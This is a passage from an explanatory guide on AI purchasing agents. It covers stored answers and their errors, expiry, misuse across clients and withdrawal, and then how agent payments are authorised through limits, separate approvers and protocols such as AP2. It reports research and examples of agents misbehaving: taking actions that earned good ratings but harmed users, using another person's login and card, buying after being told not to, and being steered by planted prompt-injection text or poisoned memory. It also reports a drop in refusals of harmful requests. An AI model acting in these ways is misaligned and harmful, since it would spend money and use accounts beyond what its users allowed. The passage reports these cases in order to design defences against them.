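Storing answers doesn't raise the error rate in this example. If the finance officer answered all 4,000 questions individually and got 3% wrong, the firm would still have 120 wrong entries, and at £4 a question it would have spent £16,000 on asking instead of £400. But people are less likely to notice stored mistakes. An officer who types 4401 instead of 4410 will probably type it correctly next time, and may then remember the slip. Once the agent has stored the answer, it stops asking, so the officer never sees the question again. The mistake is also harder to recognise because forty orders charged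 to the same code look intentional.

The damage from a wrong stored answer depends on how soon someone notices a wrong entry. If someone notices each wrong entry with probability d, and the firm corrects the stored answer immediately, one wrong answer produces an average of (1 − (1 − d)^40)/d wrong entries over 40 uses.

| Chance that someone notices each wrong entry | Wrong entries from one bad answer | Wrong entries from three |
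|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 120 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 |
| 10% | 10 | 30 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |

Checking one order in ten would prevent about three-quarters of the wrong entries if the checker caught every mistake in those orders. Stored answers are also easier to fix, because correcting one prevents the same mistake in every later order that uses it.

### Answers that were wrong from the start

The figure of 120 assumes that the firm still has only three wrong answers at the end. The number of wrong answers can grow if the agent also saves its completed orders as examples. The agent can then copy the code 4401 from a saved order, even after someone deletes the officer's mistyped reply.

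*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three agents that ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one classified attacks on computer networks. Each agent looked up similar past tasks before starting a new one. The researchers varied what each agent saved after a task and measured how often it succeeded.

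| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every task | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Tasks that a language model judged good | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Tasks that matched the known right answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

The hospital agent performed worse when it saved everything, which gave it 2,411 examples instead of 100. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agents tended to produce output similar to the stored output, even when that output was wrong. To test whether errors were responsible, the researchers replaced the driving agent's stored results with correct ones. The uncorrected agent fell further and further behind the corrected one, both when it saved everything and when a language model chose what to save.

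For the last row of the table, the researchers used the known answers to simulate a person who checks every task. A real officer would miss some errors. Even so, a firm should save a completed order as an example only after someone has compared it with the original request.

### Answers applied too widely

The officer's reply was right for the valve. The agent would charge office chairs to 4410 because it treats that reply as a general rule, so checking the reply wouldn't prevent the error.

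*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents should store general rules. In the design the researchers favour, the agent keeps records of its past runs. For each new task, it can use the most relevant records to write guidance, which it discards afterwards. The researchers tested three models on a simulated shop, household tasks described in text, and simple science experiments. Agents with this design completed an average of 59.9% of tasks they hadn't seen before, compared with 53.5% for agents that reused the raw records, 49.0% for those that stored rules, and 49.3% for those that stored both.

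The researchers also compared versions of the agent that differed only in whether they kept guidance for later tasks. On household tasks, the agent using Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7% when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, which was much better at these tasks, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%, respectively.

The results suggest that a firm should keep the original question and its officer's reply next to any rewritten version. If the agent then applied the reply to an order for chairs, the firm could see that the officer had been asked about a valve. The results don't suggest that the firm should discard its officer's answers, because these agents inferred their rules from their own runs.

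### Answers that have gone out of date

Suppose the finance department moves the packing machine from cost centre 4410 to 4425 on 1 April. The supplier's form still accepts 4410, and the firm's own accounts may too if the old code stays open for late invoices. The agent can keep using the old code for months without an error message.

Some systems delete stored items that lead to poor results. In one of Xiong and colleagues' methods, the system deleted an example once the agent had used it a set number of times and its average result was too low. When results were marked accurately, this raised the hospital agent's success rate from 38.89% to 42.65% and the network agent's from 63.33% to 67.67%. But when a language model marked the results, the network agent's rate fell from 60.67% to 53.08%. They explain that an inaccurate judge can cause the system to delete useful examples.

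Replacing old methods with better ones can also help. When Zhu and colleagues tested their hybrid memory, the version that kept adding, merging and replacing entries completed 61.0% of Amazon tasks, while a frozen version completed 48.8%.

Both methods suit procedures, such as search steps that stop working after a site is redesigned. They wouldn't catch the old cost centre, because the orders still go through and look successful. A fact like this needs either an expiry date, such as the end of the financial year, or a recheck after an event such as a change to the list of codes.

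### One approval treated as permission for the next payment

Even if a firm doesn't store approvals such as "Yes, pay it", a model that summarises past runs can turn them into a general rule. After 12 approved orders, it might write "the finance officer approves orders from this supplier", and the agent might then pay for a thirteenth order of £4,800 without asking.

The closest evidence comes from tests of agents that learn which actions earned good ratings. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the model a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose an action that had scored well before but went against the interests of the user or the firm. For example, a customer-service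 agent might offer unrequested refunds because earlier refunds had pleased customers. The researchers designed the cases to provoke such choices, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

Stored experience can also weaken limits that seem unrelated to it. In another test, a coding agent built up strategies over three rounds of software repairs. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when these strategies were added to its instructions. The test covered only one model, and the longer instructions may have caused some of the fall. Even so, the result is another reason to enforce spending limits in the controller, where stored text can't change them.

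### One client's details used for another

An accountancy practice might use one agent to buy for several clients who share a supplier. If the practice keeps all the clients' stored answers together, the agent could sign in as one client and charge another client's order to that account.

*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) measured how often agents retrieved and used another user's login in a simulated set of apps. The researchers put 763 past logins from 99 users into one store and had the system retrieve the five most relevant notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps that a task needed, those notes included another user's login. The agents seldom used one. In the main tests of this set-up, a DeepSeek model used another user's login in at most 3 of 60 runs.

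The agents did much worse when the user's own login was missing and the store presented another person's login as the user's. Seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, then acted in the wrong account in 80–94% of runs. Some of these runs passed the test's official checks. In one, the agent bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card, and all nine checks passed because they accepted a purchase from the wrong account.

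Naming the owner in each stored line, as in "earlier session for Norman", cut runs in the wrong account from 92 to 1 out of 305. A label at the end of the line was less reliable, and the agent that bought the earbuds had ignored one. When the researchers named the wrong owner, much of the misuse returned, so the controller should take the owner's name from the sign-in instead of letting a model infer it. But So and colleagues found that only separate stores for each user stopped the system from retrieving other people's logins. The practice should therefore start with separate stores and use names as a second safeguard.

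Labels are less reliable for preferences. In tests described in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the system labelled each preference with its owner and told the agent to prioritise the current user's. In some cases, the agent still followed another person's preference, such as a liking for business-class flights.

An agent can also pick the wrong client when a search hides a matching record. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), a customer lookup returned one matching record and hid a second, and agents changed the wrong customer's account. To solve this, the researchers had the lookup also take the customer's street and check it on the server. When two clients have similar names, the controller should match an account number before it retrieves any stored answers.

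### Planted text saved as an answer

A prompt injection can still affect an agent after the agent leaves the page that contained it. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) explains how a planted preference, such as "always recommend Product X", could enter an agent's saved conversation and influence every later task that reads it. This explanation is based on an analysis of how the software works, not on an actual attack. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), planted text can also spread between agents that share a store.

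Text from a web page becomes harder to recognise once a model has summarised it. A line in a product review might turn into "the firm prefers this supplier", which looks like something the finance officer said. To prevent this, the controller should create a stored answer only from a reply that the nominated person sent after signing in. It can still keep text from web pages in the run's log.

### How much did human checking add in VerificAgent?

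A firm can also have people check what an agent has learned before the agent uses it. In *VERIFICAGENT*, Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025) tried this at Microsoft with an agent that edits PowerPoint slides. Experts first wrote some basic knowledge about the program. The agent then worked through practice tasks, and after each one a language model analysed the result and added lessons to the agent's memory. Experts then corrected or deleted the false lessons, and the researchers froze the memory before the test.

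| Version | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No planning or memory | 9 of 36 | 25.00% |
| Expert knowledge and unchecked memory | 17 of 36 | 47.22% |
| Expert knowledge and corrected memory | 19 of 36 | 52.78% |

The paper reports a relative improvement of 111.1%, from 9 completed tasks to 19 out of 36. Eight of the ten extra tasks were gained before the experts checked the memory. The check added the other two, which could easily be chance with so few tasks. The first eight can't be credited to the learned memory alone, because that version also had the experts' knowledge and a planning step. The paper doesn't report results for a version with only the experts' knowledge, so it is unknown how much the learned lessons helped.

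Some of those lessons were plainly wrong. One was to move a table by cutting and pasting it, which doesn't work inside the same text box. Slides on the project, *VerificAgent*, by Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, show another correction. The agent had planned to choose orange by clicking the font colour button, but needed to click the small arrow beside it.

The researchers attributed 8 of the 19 failures in the unchecked version to memory. After the correction there were, by definition, no memory failures. But correct knowledge was often not enough to complete the task, as failures in planning rose from 3 to 7 and failures in carrying out the plan rose from 8 to 10.

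With a tool that highlighted doubtful phrases, reviewers checked 50 entries in about 7 minutes, compared with an hour using a spreadsheet. At £48 an hour, reviewing 100 entries with the tool would cost about £11. But checking the officer's answers would take longer, because eight seconds per entry is too short to look up which machine a cost centre belongs to.

Reviewers may be more useful for catching planted rules. Nguyen and colleagues tried to plant 60 harmful instructions in the agent's memory, including one never to ask before deleting old versions of files. Automatic filters stopped 47, and the reviewers removed the other 13. With only 13 cases, the reviewers' true catch rate could be as low as about 80%. Even that is far higher than the 13.6% of testers who refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps because the reviewers had no task to finish and only had to read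 a list of rules.

### What to record with each answer

A stored answer needs enough information for someone else to judge it later. The record for the cost centre might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer | Charge replacement parts for the packing machine to cost centre 4410 |
| Original question and reply | "Which cost centre should this valve use?" "4410" |
| Who said it | The finance officer, signed in to the firm's approval system |
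| When | 3 March, 10.42 am |
| Scope | Parts for the packing machine, from any supplier |
| Evidence | The machine's entry in the firm's accounts shows 4410 |
| Expires | 31 March, or earlier if finance changes its codes |
| Who may change it | The finance officer or their deputy |
| Orders that relied on it | 1187, 1203 and 1219 |

The controller already has most of this. The officer only needs to confirm the scope, and a program can often find the evidence. But the evidence must be relevant to the answer. A program that only checks whether 4410 is a valid code will also accept a valid code for the wrong machine.

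Repeated use of a stored answer is not evidence that it is correct. The survey of memory security describes a loop in which an agent mentions something from a stored profile, the user replies without correcting it, and the system assigns it higher confidence. The same could happen if a payment request shows "Cost centre 4410" and the officer approves the request out of habit. The controller shouldn't record that approval as a new confirmation of the code.

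The firm also has to decide who may change an answer, because people will disagree. If a maintenance engineer tells the agent to use 4425, the newer reply shouldn't automatically replace the officer's. The controller should keep the existing answer, mark it as disputed and ask the officer.

### How to withdraw an answer

Suppose the officer mistyped the code as 4401 in March and discovers this on 12 June, after the agent has used it on 14 orders. Deleting the answer would stop the agent from retrieving it but would leave those orders wrong. A full withdrawal takes five steps:

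1. Suspend the answer at once, including for orders in progress.
2. List the orders that used it, and any saved plans, rules or examples that came from those orders.
3. Correct the 14 orders in the accounts, and correct or delete the plans, rules and examples.
4. Save 4410 as a new entry that refers to the old one. If someone overwrites the old entry, the firm can no longer tell which orders used which code.
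5. Run a test order, stop it before payment, and check that 4401 doesn't reappear.

Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a stored rule doesn't change the records of runs that followed it. A model can later read those records and write the same rule again. The researchers found associations between old and new faulty rules that fit this explanation but don't prove it.

A faulty rule can lead a system to save another faulty rule. Let q be the chance that the records used to write a new rule include a run that had a faulty rule available. Let α be the chance that the new rule is then faulty too, and η the chance that the system saves it. The chance of all three is qαη. With made-up values of 20%, 50% and 80%, this is 8% for each new rule. If the system writes ten rules, and the outcomes for different rules are independent, it has a 57% chance of saving at least one faulty rule in this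 way.

The firm can reduce q to zero by leaving those runs out, but only if it knows which ones they are, so the controller should save with each run the reference number of every stored answer it gave to the model. The resulting list will include some orders that the bad answer didn't affect, so someone still has to check it.

### Personal data in stored answers

A record of who supplied an answer is usually personal data, even if the answer itself, such as a cost centre, is not. Stored answers may also contain home addresses for deliveries or the medical reason an employee needs a particular chair. The UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, applies to this information. The firm must have a lawful basis for keeping personal data and must tell people how it uses that data. It must also keep the data accurate and secure, collect no more than it needs, and delete what it no longer needs.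 Stricter rules apply to health information.

People can ask for a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data deleted. The firm normally has a month to respond. Responding is much easier if the firm can search the store by person and trace each answer into saved plans and examples. If an outside company hosts the agent, the contract should require that company to help with these requests and delete its own copies.

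The simplest protection is to store less. For a delivery to an employee's home, the agent can store the instruction "use the address in the staff directory" and look up the address for each order. The address then stays in one place, and the agent always gets the current one.

Deleting data can conflict with the need to trace past orders. A firm may have to keep the invoice for a chair for several years for tax purposes, and a request for deletion doesn't override that duty. The firm can delete the answer from the store that the agent searches and keep the invoice in the accounts, which fewer people can access. The duty to keep the invoice doesn't require the firm to keep the medical reason for the purchase.

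### Do strict limits bring the questions back?

Narrow scopes and expiry dates may make the agent start asking again, which the firm wanted to avoid. There is also some evidence that safeguards can make agents less successful. In So and colleagues' tests, when the store contained no one else's logins, naming the owner of each login reduced the number of tasks each model completed successfully by three to five.

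For expiry dates, the firm can work out how often a recheck is worthwhile. Suppose the agent uses an answer n times a year, the answer has a chance h of changing in a year, each wrong use costs L, and each recheck costs c. If the agent rechecks every T years, the rechecks cost c/T a year. An answer that changes between two rechecks stays wrong for half the interval on average, so the errors cost about nhLT/2 a year. The total is lowest when:

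T = √(2c/(nhL))

If a stored answer is used 40 times a year and has a 12% chance of changing, and each recheck costs £4 and each error £10, the cheapest policy is to recheck about every five months. Rechecks and remaining errors would then cost about £20 a year in total. Asking on every order would cost £160 a year, and never rechecking would cost about £190 over the first three years. With a five-month expiry date, the agent would ask two or three questions a year and avoid most of the errors.

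If each error costs £480, the best interval falls to about three weeks and the total rises to about £136 a year. Asking every time costs only slightly more, so storing the answer saves the firm very little. The objection is therefore fair when mistakes are expensive, but in those cases it is sensible to keep asking.

Rechecks can also cost less than £4. A program can look up a cost centre in the accounts without involving anyone. The officer could review a list of 20 preferences once a quarter, although a long list may encourage the same habit of approving everything.

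The same reasoning applies to deciding which cases a stored answer covers. Suppose the firm buys a second machine and the agent has to decide whether "4410" covers its parts too. Asking once costs £4, while a wrong guess could put the wrong code on 40 orders and cost £400. Assuming the officer makes no mistakes, the agent should ask if there is more than a 1% chance that the second machine has a different code. If the answer would be used for only one order, a wrong guess would cost £10, so the threshold would be 40%.

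## How should a payment made by an agent be authorised?

An agent should be able to pay only when the purchase fits limits that the firm set in advance and that a program outside the model enforces. A spending limit is the easiest control to enforce, but an agent can stay within it and still buy the wrong thing. If the limits aren't enough to separate good purchases from bad ones, a person who can judge the purchase should approve it before the payment is made.

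### A goal, a budget and a purchase

A user can authorise a goal, a budget or a purchase. A goal is the result the user wants, such as having the packing machine running by Thursday. A budget is the most the agent may spend, such as £500. A purchase is a specific deal, such as one VX-204M valve from the usual supplier for £480, which the firm can return for a £30 fee.

Someone who approves the purchase has settled nearly everything. Someone who approves only the budget has left the agent to choose the product, the seller and the terms. With £500 to spend on the valve, the agent could make several bad choices:

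- It could take a non-refundable offer for £465. That saves £15 if the valve fits, but loses £465 instead of £30 if it doesn't. If the agent has a 10% chance of picking the wrong version, the cheaper offer costs the firm £30 more on average.
- It could leave a box ticked that adds a maintenance plan at £15 a month. The first payment is £495, and the plan costs £180 a year.
- It could buy from an unknown seller for £470, and the valve might be a copy with no warranty.

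*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives the example of an agent booking a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised every payment and each seller delivered what the agent ordered, but the holiday is not what the family wanted.

A user can also give an agent a goal without giving it permission to spend money. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. It can do so because it holds an access token, a digital pass that the user may have approved weeks earlier. The shop receives a valid token but not the instruction against buying, which stays with the agent's provider. A firm can prevent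 this by giving the agent no means of payment until somebody has approved a purchase or a budget.

### What each control stops

The table shows how four automatic controls would deal with mistakes on the £480 order. None of them catches the wrong version of the valve or the non-refundable offer.

| Mistake | £500 limit per payment | List of permitted sellers | Single-use card | £2,000 monthly limit |
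|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable offer at £465 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Maintenance plan at £15 a month | Missed | Missed | Stops later charges | Missed |
| Unknown seller at £470 | Missed | Stopped | Stopped if the card works at only one seller | Missed |
| Wrong version of the valve at £480 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Ten orders instead of one | Missed | Missed | Stopped after the first | Stopped after the fourth |

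Approval at the point of payment can catch every mistake in the table, but only if the request shows the relevant facts and the officer notices them. If the request shows "£465, usual supplier" but not the return terms, the officer can't see the problem. Officers also get into the habit of approving requests, so approval can't replace the firm's other controls.

The payment system or the controller should enforce the spending limit, as with any standing permission. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) describes systems that check the amount and the recipient before the agent's request runs, and block the request if the check fails. The limit should also be close to the expected price. For the £480 valve, a £500 limit lets the agent overpay by at most £20, while a £1,000 limit lets it overpay by up to £520.

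A list of permitted sellers stops the agent from paying an unknown company or an imitation of the supplier's site. A marketplace can host thousands of sellers on one website, so the list has to name the seller as well as the site. The list doesn't stop a permitted seller from adding a plan to the basket.

A single-use virtual card is a card number that the issuer creates for one payment, often with its own maximum amount and expiry date. A number stolen after the payment is useless. The card also reduces the risk of paying twice after a timeout, because the issuer should refuse a second charge. According to Cross, the payments processor FIS argued in October for giving each agent a similar virtual card, with a spending limit, a list of permitted sellers and automatic expiry.

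These cards can also cause problems. A supplier that sends an order in two parcels may charge for each separately, and the second charge will fail. Blocking the card doesn't cancel a contract, so the firm may still owe £15 a month for the maintenance plan. If the agent can create a new card at any time, the cards no longer limit the number of orders.

### Who may ask and who may approve

Many firms already require one person to request a purchase and another to approve it, a practice called separation of duties. For the £480 order, the maintenance engineer requests the valve and the finance officer approves the spending, so neither can buy anything alone.

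The agent should have only the engineer's role in this arrangement. It should be able to request a payment but not to approve one, add a permitted seller or raise a limit. If the agent runs in the officer's browser session, it can probably do all of these, and so can anyone who takes control of it with a prompt injection. The officer should therefore approve payments through a separate login, preferably on a separate device.

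Separation of duties doesn't stop a mistake that both people accept. If the engineer writes VX-204N by accident, the officer has no reason to object. Separation works better when each person confirms what they know, so the engineer checks the product code in the basket and the officer checks the price and terms. A very small firm may not have two suitable people for every order, but it can still require a second person's approval for orders above a certain amount.

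### Limits on total spending

The firm needs a limit on total spending as well as on each payment. With only a £500 limit per payment, an agent could spend £20,000 in 40 orders, or split a £4,800 purchase into ten payments of £480.

The program should reserve the money for a payment as soon as it authorises it, and release the money only if the payment definitely fails. Suppose £600 of the month's budget is left and the agent starts two £480 payments at the same moment. If the program counts only completed payments, it allows both, and the firm goes £360 over its limit. If it reserves £480 for the first payment, £120 is left, which is too little for the second. After a timeout, the program should keep the money reserved until someone finds out whether the payment went through.

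A limit should also apply to the combined spending of every agent and card that draws on the same budget. Three agents with monthly limits of £2,000 each can spend £6,000 a month, even if the finance department thinks the limit is £2,000 in total.

Some commitments barely affect this month's spending. If the maintenance plan has a minimum term of a year, it adds £15 to the first payment but commits the firm to £180, so the program should count the full amount. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, warns that ten purchases can each be within the rules but together leave a firm dependent on one supplier or tied to overlapping contracts. A spending limit can't detect this, so someone has to review the agent's purchases as a group every month or so.

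Card companies have a similar problem, because no single company sees everything an agent buys for a customer. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has proposed shared "Intent Services" in a draft framework. Sellers and card issuers could use these services to register and look up what a customer has authorised, including cumulative budgets and recurring purchases. EMVCo took comments on the draft until 30 September.

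### How AP2 records what the user allowed

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, with support from more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 lets sellers and payment companies check what the user allowed without relying on the agent's account.

AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user allowed an agent to buy or pay. A digital signature is a code made with the signer's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since. AP2 also uses hashes, short codes calculated from a document, to link one record to another. Changing even one letter of a document changes its hash.

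The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the recipient and the payment method. It goes to the seller's payment processor, the card network if one is involved, and the credential provider, which holds the user's payment details. Older articles describe an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate, which are the names from the 2025 launch.

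Suppose the finance officer is available to approve the £480 order. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the procedure:

1. The agent fills the basket, and the supplier signs a record of the checkout.
2. The agent selects a payment method and drafts both mandates.
3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, shows the mandates to the officer.
4. The officer approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both. Each mandate contains the hash of the supplier's checkout record, so nobody can use it for a different basket.
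5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the supplier, which compares the mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.
7. The supplier's payment processor checks that the token and the checkout match. It signs a receipt for the payment, and the supplier signs one for the order.

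Either the officer or the company that provides the agent can sign in step 4. The officer signs with a digital credential issued by an outside organisation, such as a card issuer. The company signs with its own key after the officer approves. Having the company sign is simpler, but the signature then shows only that the company claims to have the officer's consent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the company to keep this key where the agent can't use it.

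### When the user is absent

Version 0.1 of AP2 covered only purchases that the user approved on the spot. Version 0.2 also lets the user approve limits in advance and be away when the agent buys.

The officer does this by signing "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished basket. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it writes "closed" mandates for that exact basket and signs them with its own key. The seller and the payment companies receive both kinds and check that the purchase fits the limits. The open mandates name the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's secret key. Open mandates should expire as soon as the task allows.

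For the £480 order, the officer might sign these limits:

| Limit | Value | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The usual supplier | The supplier and the credential provider |
| Items | One VX-204M valve | The supplier |
| Amount | Up to £500 | The credential provider |
| Payment date | Before Thursday | The credential provider |

If the agent picks VX-204N, the supplier should reject the order because that code isn't in the mandate. An order that lists the £15 maintenance plan as a separate item should fail too, since AP2's *Checkout Mandate* requires the basket to match the list with nothing left over. Express delivery at £25 would take the total to £505, above the maximum. The supplier or the credential provider can also send a doubtful purchase back to the officer for direct approval.

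The non-refundable £465 valve would meet every condition in the table if the supplier used the same product code for both offers. The specification defines only two kinds of limit on a checkout, one for sellers and one for items. In its example, the seller's signed record includes the return policy, but no limit refers to it. Delivery has the same gap, because the date limit applies to the payment and not to when the valve arrives. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but a limit on return terms would help only if the supplier's software could check it.

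The credential provider receives a hash of the checkout but not the list of items. This protects the firm's privacy, but it means only the supplier compares the items with the mandate before payment. If the supplier skips that check, the error may be found only in a dispute, when somebody looks at the two mandates together.

For repeated purchases, AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a total budget and a limit on how often the agent may pay. With a £2,000 budget, the credential provider should refuse a fifth £480 order, because the first four would come to £1,920. Each budget applies to one mandate, so an officer who signs two £2,000 mandates has allowed £4,000 of spending.

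The AP2 specification assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it treats the agent itself as a possible attacker. The agent could, for example, use the same open mandate for several purchases. AP2 forbids this unless the agent has a signed receipt showing that the first attempt failed, and suggests that ordinary code should check each mandate before signing it with the agent's key. Payment companies may also reject repeated purchases, but the specification doesn't require them to, so a firm should ask its provider whether it rejects them.

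The protocol is still a draft and contains mistakes. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of pence or cents, but one example gives 100.50. A developer who followed that example could enter 500 to mean £500 and set a limit of £5 instead.

An agent that buys through an ordinary supplier's website can't use these mandates unless the supplier signs its checkouts and verifies what the agent sends back. Many small suppliers of machine parts probably won't do this soon, so a firm buying from them will have to rely on its own spending limits, cards and approvals.

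### How other payment schemes compare

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed in 2025, covers a single purchase. It powered Instant Checkout in ChatGPT. The user pressed "Buy" and confirmed the order, delivery and payment details, and the seller handled the rest with its existing systems. VentureBeat reported at the time that the protocol was in use with Etsy sellers, while AP2 was not yet in any consumer product. OpenAI has since shelved checkout inside ChatGPT, according to Wagman.

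The card networks put more emphasis on limits. Visa and OpenAI announced in June 2026 that they were connecting Visa's payment tools to OpenAI's agents. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that users would be able to set spending caps, restrict sellers and require approvals. Visa expected people to approve most purchases themselves at first, according to Fortune (2026). Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a seller identify the agent visiting its site. An unofficial guide, Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, contrasts this with AP2, which records what the user authorised. A supplier could identify the agent without knowing whether the finance officer agreed to the purchase.

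Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2. Mastercard developed it with Google. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure sign-in, describes it as compatible with AP2. Mastercard has also announced that agents will be able to buy services for businesses. In Fortune's example, a coffee shop authorises an agent to buy web and advertising services for a campaign. That goal can be interpreted in many ways and is much harder to express as a list of product codes than the valve order.

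American Express published its own framework, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) describes four stages. The system records the customer's instructions and limits, and the customer approves them. It then creates a reference number and a token that proves the approval. The agent exchanges that token for a temporary payment credential, and the system uses both identifiers to check the rest of the purchase. The card issuer therefore learns before the payment, rather than during a dispute, what the customer wanted. American Express had no live integrations when it published the framework.

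Instructions have to be specific enough for a program to check a payment against them. It can do this with "VX-204M, up to £500" but not with "the best valve". American Express has warned that a planned scheme to protect cardholders from agents' errors may not cover instructions that use words such as "best" or "really nice".

The Legal Context Protocol addresses the return terms that AP2's limits do not cover. According to PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, it records the terms that the seller offered and the agent accepted, and halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. This would leave a record that the agent had accepted non-refundable terms for the valve. But £465 is not a large sum for many firms and the supplier is familiar, so the protocol might not halt that order unless the firm also required approval for non-refundable purchases.

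### Products and standards in autumn 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) announced a wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, that requires a security check for every purchase. The user saves a card once. When the agent is ready to pay, the user sees the seller, the items, the total and the chosen card, and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that this number works with existing checkouts, so sellers don't have to adopt a new protocol as they would for AP2, although some sites may block the agent or reject the payment.

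Users of the wallet approve individual purchases and can't yet set a budget. OpenAI plans to add limits on spending, product categories and time periods after the first release, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. OpenAI also warns that an approved payment doesn't necessarily mean the seller has received an order, so the agent still has to look for a confirmation. The wallet is only available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with US cards, so the British firm that needs a valve can't use it.

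Walmart announced its Agent Profiles feature in October. Cross reported that it would let customers set a spending limit or require approval before an agent completes a purchase, and that Walmart planned to launch it in November. Limits enforced by the shop are useful because a faulty agent can't change them, but they apply only to that shop. A firm that buys from 30 suppliers would need 30 sets of limits, and none of them would control its total spending.

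The number of competing schemes is one reason the FIDO Alliance has become involved. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on how agents prove who they are acting for, and said it would develop specifications for agents' payments. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group, which is starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. The group will evaluate and develop both further, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, so the final standard may differ from AP2's current version. McConvey (2026) reported in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that Visa, Mastercard and the Singapore-based payments company Ant International are also working to make their protocols compatible.

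### A valid signature on a bad choice

A valid signature shows that someone gave permission, not that the agent understood what they wanted. In AP2, the agent drafts the mandates. If it wrongly takes "replacement valve" to mean VX-204N, it will put that code in the mandate. An officer who doesn't know the codes may sign it, and every later check will then confirm that the agent bought what the mandate allowed.

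An attacker can produce the same result on purpose. Thoughtworks reports that researchers testing AP2 manipulated the information an agent used to decide what to buy. This kind of attack doesn't require a stolen card or a forged signature. For example, a hidden line on a product page might persuade the agent that only the £499 version of the valve suits the firm's machine, and the payment would go through normally.

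The identity checks can't catch this either. At the FIDO Alliance's autumn conference, the technology chief of iProov, a company that sells identity checks, raised the problem that an agent can have a valid passkey even though nobody has verified its specific intent. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* also quotes an official from the US standards agency NIST on the opposite danger, "consent exhaustion", which occurs if every action needs a fresh approval.

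Mandates still limit the damage. If the mandate is for one VX-204M valve, up to £500, from the usual supplier, an attacker who controls the agent's choices can do little more than make the firm pay £20 too much or accept bad terms. If the officer signed a mandate for "any valve, any seller, up to £5,000", the attacker could steal nearly all of the £5,000. A more specific mandate leaves less to the agent's judgement, but someone has to know the right product code in advance.

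Wagman wants mandates to include the user's priorities and the conditions under which the agent must ask the user, such as before buying anything non-refundable. That rule is practical because software can check a yes-or-no field for refunds. A rule such as "choose sensibly between price and quality" would still depend on a language model's judgement, since a model would have to decide whether the agent had followed it.

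The program that compares the basket with the engineer's original request can also check the draft mandate before the officer signs it. That comparison needs an exact identifier, so the purchase form should require the product code or the machine's model number.

### Which orders need a person?

Wagman argues that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. That criticism is fair for a consumer product but matters less to a firm, where the officer would have to approve a £480 order even if a colleague placed it. The agent still saves that colleague 15 minutes of searching and form-filling.

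Having an officer approve every order is still wasteful. Suppose 10% of orders are wrong, a wrong order loses its full price, and each approval costs £4. If the officer catches 80% of the wrong orders, approval is worthwhile for orders above £50. The threshold rises to about £103 if the officer catches 39%, and to about £294 at 13.6%. A less attentive officer should therefore see fewer orders, and the firm should put more effort into automatic checks.

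The price isn't the only reason to involve a person. Thoughtworks suggests standing permission with firm caps for cheap, well-defined purchases, extra checks for new suppliers and long contracts, and explicit approval for some irreversible actions whatever they cost. For the purchasing firm, that could look like this:

| Order | How the firm authorises it |
|---|---|
| Returnable part under £50, exact code, permitted seller | Automatic limits on the payment and the monthly total |
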